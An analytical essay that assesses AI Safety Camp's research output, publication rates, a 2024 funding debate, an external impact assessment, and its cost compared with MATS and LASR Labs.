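The oldest of them goes back to the first camp in 2018. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied what reinforcement learning agents do when their surroundings react to predictions of their behaviour. NeurIPS accepted "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" as a spotlight in 2021, more than three years after the camp. Linsefors had started the camp, so the paper wasn't purely the work of newcomers.

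The ninth camp, in early 2024, produced two such papers. *Representation Noising*, by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, proposes a defence for language models that anyone can download. An attacker can easily undo such a model's safety training by training it further on harmful material. The defence disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text in advance, which leaves the attacker less to recover. The preprint appeared in May 2024, a month after the camp ended, and the team presented the work at NeurIPS that December. At the eighth camp, Domenic Rosati had been on a team led by Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the goal misgeneralization paper.

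*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which ICLR accepted for 2025, describes a simplified kind of network layer that researchers can analyse directly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is easier to miss as a camp output because the organisers' public list mentions only an early piece of the work, Michael Pearce's analysis of a network that recognises handwritten digits. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the work "first started" at the camp, and MATS, a full-time research fellowship, supported Pearce and Alice Rigg while they worked on it. An earlier version, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), cites a paper by Lee Sharkey as its inspiration.

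The goal misgeneralization paper is fairly typical of the camp's few papers at top venues. These papers tend to involve people with research experience, and most needed a lot of work or support after the camp.

### The publication rate

Most camp projects produce something more modest than the goal misgeneralization paper. The organisers' list for the first nine camps has 84 entries: 58 blog posts or placeholders for them, 15 papers or drafts, and 11 pieces of software. Teams that finished nothing may be missing from the list, so any rate should be calculated from the number of projects the camp ran.

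| Camp | Projects | Known top-venue papers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 |
| Second | at least 8 | 0 |
| Third | at least 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | at least 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 6 | 1 |
| Sixth | at least 6 | 0 |
| Seventh | at least 1 | 0 |
| Eighth | 14 | 0 |
| Ninth | 26 | 2 |
| Tenth | 27 | 0 |
| **Total** | **at least 101** | **4** |

The figures marked "at least" are the number of separate teams with something on the list, and they are probably too low. Holton and Yagudin tracked 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. If that was everybody, the sixth camp had 47 participants, since the fourth had 32 and the fifth had 22. If teams were about as large as those in the fifth camp, there were roughly nine in the fourth and thirteen in the sixth, or twelve more than the table shows. With a few more missing teams in the second, third and seventh camps, the total could be around 120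 teams.

The main estimate, and a low and a high alternative, are then:

4 ÷ 101 ≈ 4.0 per cent

3 ÷ 120 = 2.5 per cent

4 ÷ 74 ≈ 5.4 per cent

The low figure is based on the larger number of projects and excludes the bilinear paper because MATS supported much of the work. The high figure excludes the tenth camp, whose teams have had the least time to publish. With so few successes, luck could also have affected the results considerably. Four out of 101 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 1 to 10 per cent.

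Many of these projects were never going to produce a machine-learning paper. At the eighth camp, one team drafted text for European AI safety standards and another wrote stories about AI getting out of control (AI Safety Camp, 2023). For the tenth edition, the camp's reported outputs include a flyer campaign in San Francisco and a course on legal liability. By a rough count, about half of that edition's 27 projects did the kind of research that ICML might consider. If the same was true of earlier camps, about 8 per cent of the eligible projects reached a top venue. That is respectable for part-time teams of mostly new researchers, but such papers were still uncommon.

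### The dispute of January 2024

The organisers' appeal for money in January 2024 started an argument about whether the camp's research had got worse. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, looked at the papers listed on the camp's Manifund page and found only two from 2022 or later, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. He counted 52 participants in the most recent camp and called two papers "a pretty poor rate".

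Kwa seems to have dated the goal misgeneralization paper by its 2021 preprint. If he had used the conference date, he would have found three recent papers, one of them at a top venue. But the earlier date suits his question better, because he was asking about the quality of recent camps and the team had met in 2021.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that the page listed only eight papers altogether, so the rate had hardly dropped. On those numbers, output fell from six papers in four years to two in the next two years, or from 1.5 a year to one, but eight papers are far too few to show a real decline. The sample is also too small to show a decline in top-venue papers. If every project had a 4 per cent chance of producing one, the 21 known teams in the sixth, seventh and eighth camps would still have had a 42 per cent chance of producing none.

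Linsefors also noted that alumni had many publications the page did not list. She agreed that the camp's participants were on average less talented than those at MATS, but said the camp deliberately set a lower bar to let in good people whom more selective programmes miss. Remmelt Ellen wrote that the organisers do not focus on getting papers into highly selective venues. He regarded publications as a "sanity check" and said a fall in the relative number of papers, grants and jobs from later camps would have worried him.

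Kwa answered that peer review at least checks that work is new, clearly explained and above some minimum standard. He had also compared a post by one of the eighth camp's teams with a post of his own that took nine person-weeks. He thought the team's post was slightly worse and estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and pointed out that the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject.

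Oliver Habryka's criticism was harder to answer because he judged the project leads and their proposals rather than counting papers. He had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund before what he thought was the 2023 edition. He found the leads markedly worse than in previous years and was enthusiastic about only a small fraction of the teams, so he recommended against funding. He still felt good about the fund's grants to earlier camps, but no longer considered their results a good guide to what the camp would do next.

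If Habryka was right, a success from 2021 is little evidence about later editions. The ninth camp, which was just starting when this argument took place, produced two of AI Safety Camp's four top-venue papers. That counts somewhat against him, at least as far as publications go. But if each project had a steady 4 per cent chance of success, two or more of 26 projects would succeed 28 per cent of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of improvement. Habryka was also judging whether the research would help make AI safe, and a conference might well accept work he thought unhelpful.

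### Arb Research's assessment

Holton and Yagudin tried to measure how many new researchers the camp produces. Of the 101 participants they tracked, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they may not have needed the camp. Excluding them left 8 people, or 7.9 per cent of those tracked, who had plausibly changed career direction.

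The 24 replies to their survey came from about a tenth of attendees. Four called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If nobody who didn't reply had changed course because of the camp, the share of attendees who did would be 4 in 249, or 1.6 per cent. Holton thought 5 to 10 per cent was the most reasonable estimate, and gave that range a 70 per cent probability.

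Their estimate of cost assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000:

$60,000 ÷ (100 × 5%) = $12,000 per new researcher

$300,000 ÷ (100 × 10%) = $30,000 per new researcher

This is the range in their summary, but it pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000, which better reflect how uncertain the estimate is. For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 for a year of one person's training.

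This assessment warrants caution because the camp commissioned it, and both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were alumni with friends in the community. Holton had no such connection and investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. The report cites Leech himself as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. In the January discussion, Habryka doubted that people often publish strongly negative findings about whoever is paying them.

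Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. When they counted new researchers, they also excluded papers from camp projects and their follow-up work, so the goal misgeneralization paper added nothing to the 21 or the 8. Their assessment is therefore separate evidence about the camp. It concerns how many careers the camp changes, which can't be inferred from the paper's quality, and it doesn't show how often the camp produces good papers.

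### How the camp has changed since 2021

By 2023 each team had a research lead, who proposed the project and worked on it with the others. Earlier teams had chosen their own topics. Linsefors explained that leading a specific project is much easier than general mentoring, so the camp could draw on many more people than the few well-known researchers other programmes compete for. The camp now requires leads of research projects to have some research experience, but a year of a doctorate or a previous camp is enough.

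This allowed the camp to grow quickly. According to AI Safety Camp, the ninth edition opened applications for 29 projects, and 26 went ahead. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the edition finished with 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff of any camp so far.

The range of subjects widened too. Ellen believes that nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and he oversees projects that aim to stop or slow its development. Linsefors, who thinks alignment is probably possible, ran the other stream until she stepped back from organising in 2025. Robert Kralisch then took charge of conceptual and technical research. The wider range makes the overall publication rate a poorer measure than it used to be, because a team that campaigns for a pause in AI development has no reason to submit papers to ICML.

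Funding has been a problem throughout this period. Open Philanthropy assessed the camp and declined to fund it. The head of its capacity-building team later said the organisers' involvement in protests had not been a factor. In early 2025 Habryka wrote that his main reason for not supporting the camp was Ellen, whose arguments about AI he found incomprehensible. Linsefors replied that she would not have rejected any project Ellen had accepted, and Bushnaq thought the recent camps still looked good.

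The camp survived, and its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. That edition's home page listed 27 public projects and asked participants for ten hours a week. In late January, Ellen was asking for at least $20,000 on Manifund in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, and had raised nothing there with 41 days left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations, up to a remaining $90,000. The camp also planned to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, which would address part of Habryka's complaint about the projects.

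### Other research programmes

MATS and LASR Labs ask for far more time than the camp and give people far more help. MATS is offering a twelve-week fellowship in early 2027 with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations. LASR Labs runs for thirteen weeks, with full-time teams of three or four, and organises the programme around writing and submitting a paper. At 40 hours a week, a LASR team of four would work about 2,080 hours, compared with 650 for a camp team of five working ten hours a week over the same period.

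| | AI Safety Camp | MATS | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About three months, part-time | 12 weeks, full-time | 13 weeks, full-time |
| Guidance | A project lead, often early in their career | Researchers from leading organisations | A programme structured around writing a paper |
| Selection | Deliberately low bar | Highly selective | Competitive |
| Support for participants | Small stipends, when there is money | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and computing | Not compared here |

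MATS and LASR Labs very likely turn a larger share of their projects into top-venue papers than the camp does. SPAR would be a fairer comparison because it is also part-time, though its project leads are usually more established researchers.

Published totals may include workshop papers, or papers that a team has submitted but no conference has accepted. Counting workshop papers would add at least three of the camp's projects and raise its rate from 4 to about 7 per cent. Adding two journal papers would bring it to 9 per cent.

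AI Safety Camp also costs far less per person than MATS. For its eleventh edition, the camp budgeted about $61,000, including savings, to run 25 projects without stipends. With five people on each project, that is just under $500 a person. A MATS fellow's stipend alone is about $17,700 over twelve weeks, or 36 times as much.

At the camp's past rate, 25 projects would lead to about one top-venue paper, for $61,000 in organising costs. Counting only stipends, MATS would need one such paper from every three or four fellows to match that cost, and a higher rate if its computing and housing were included. But the camp's figure understates the full cost of a paper, because other funders often pay for the work that turns a camp project into a conference paper. MATS was one of those funders for the bilinear paper, and could fairly include it in its own total.
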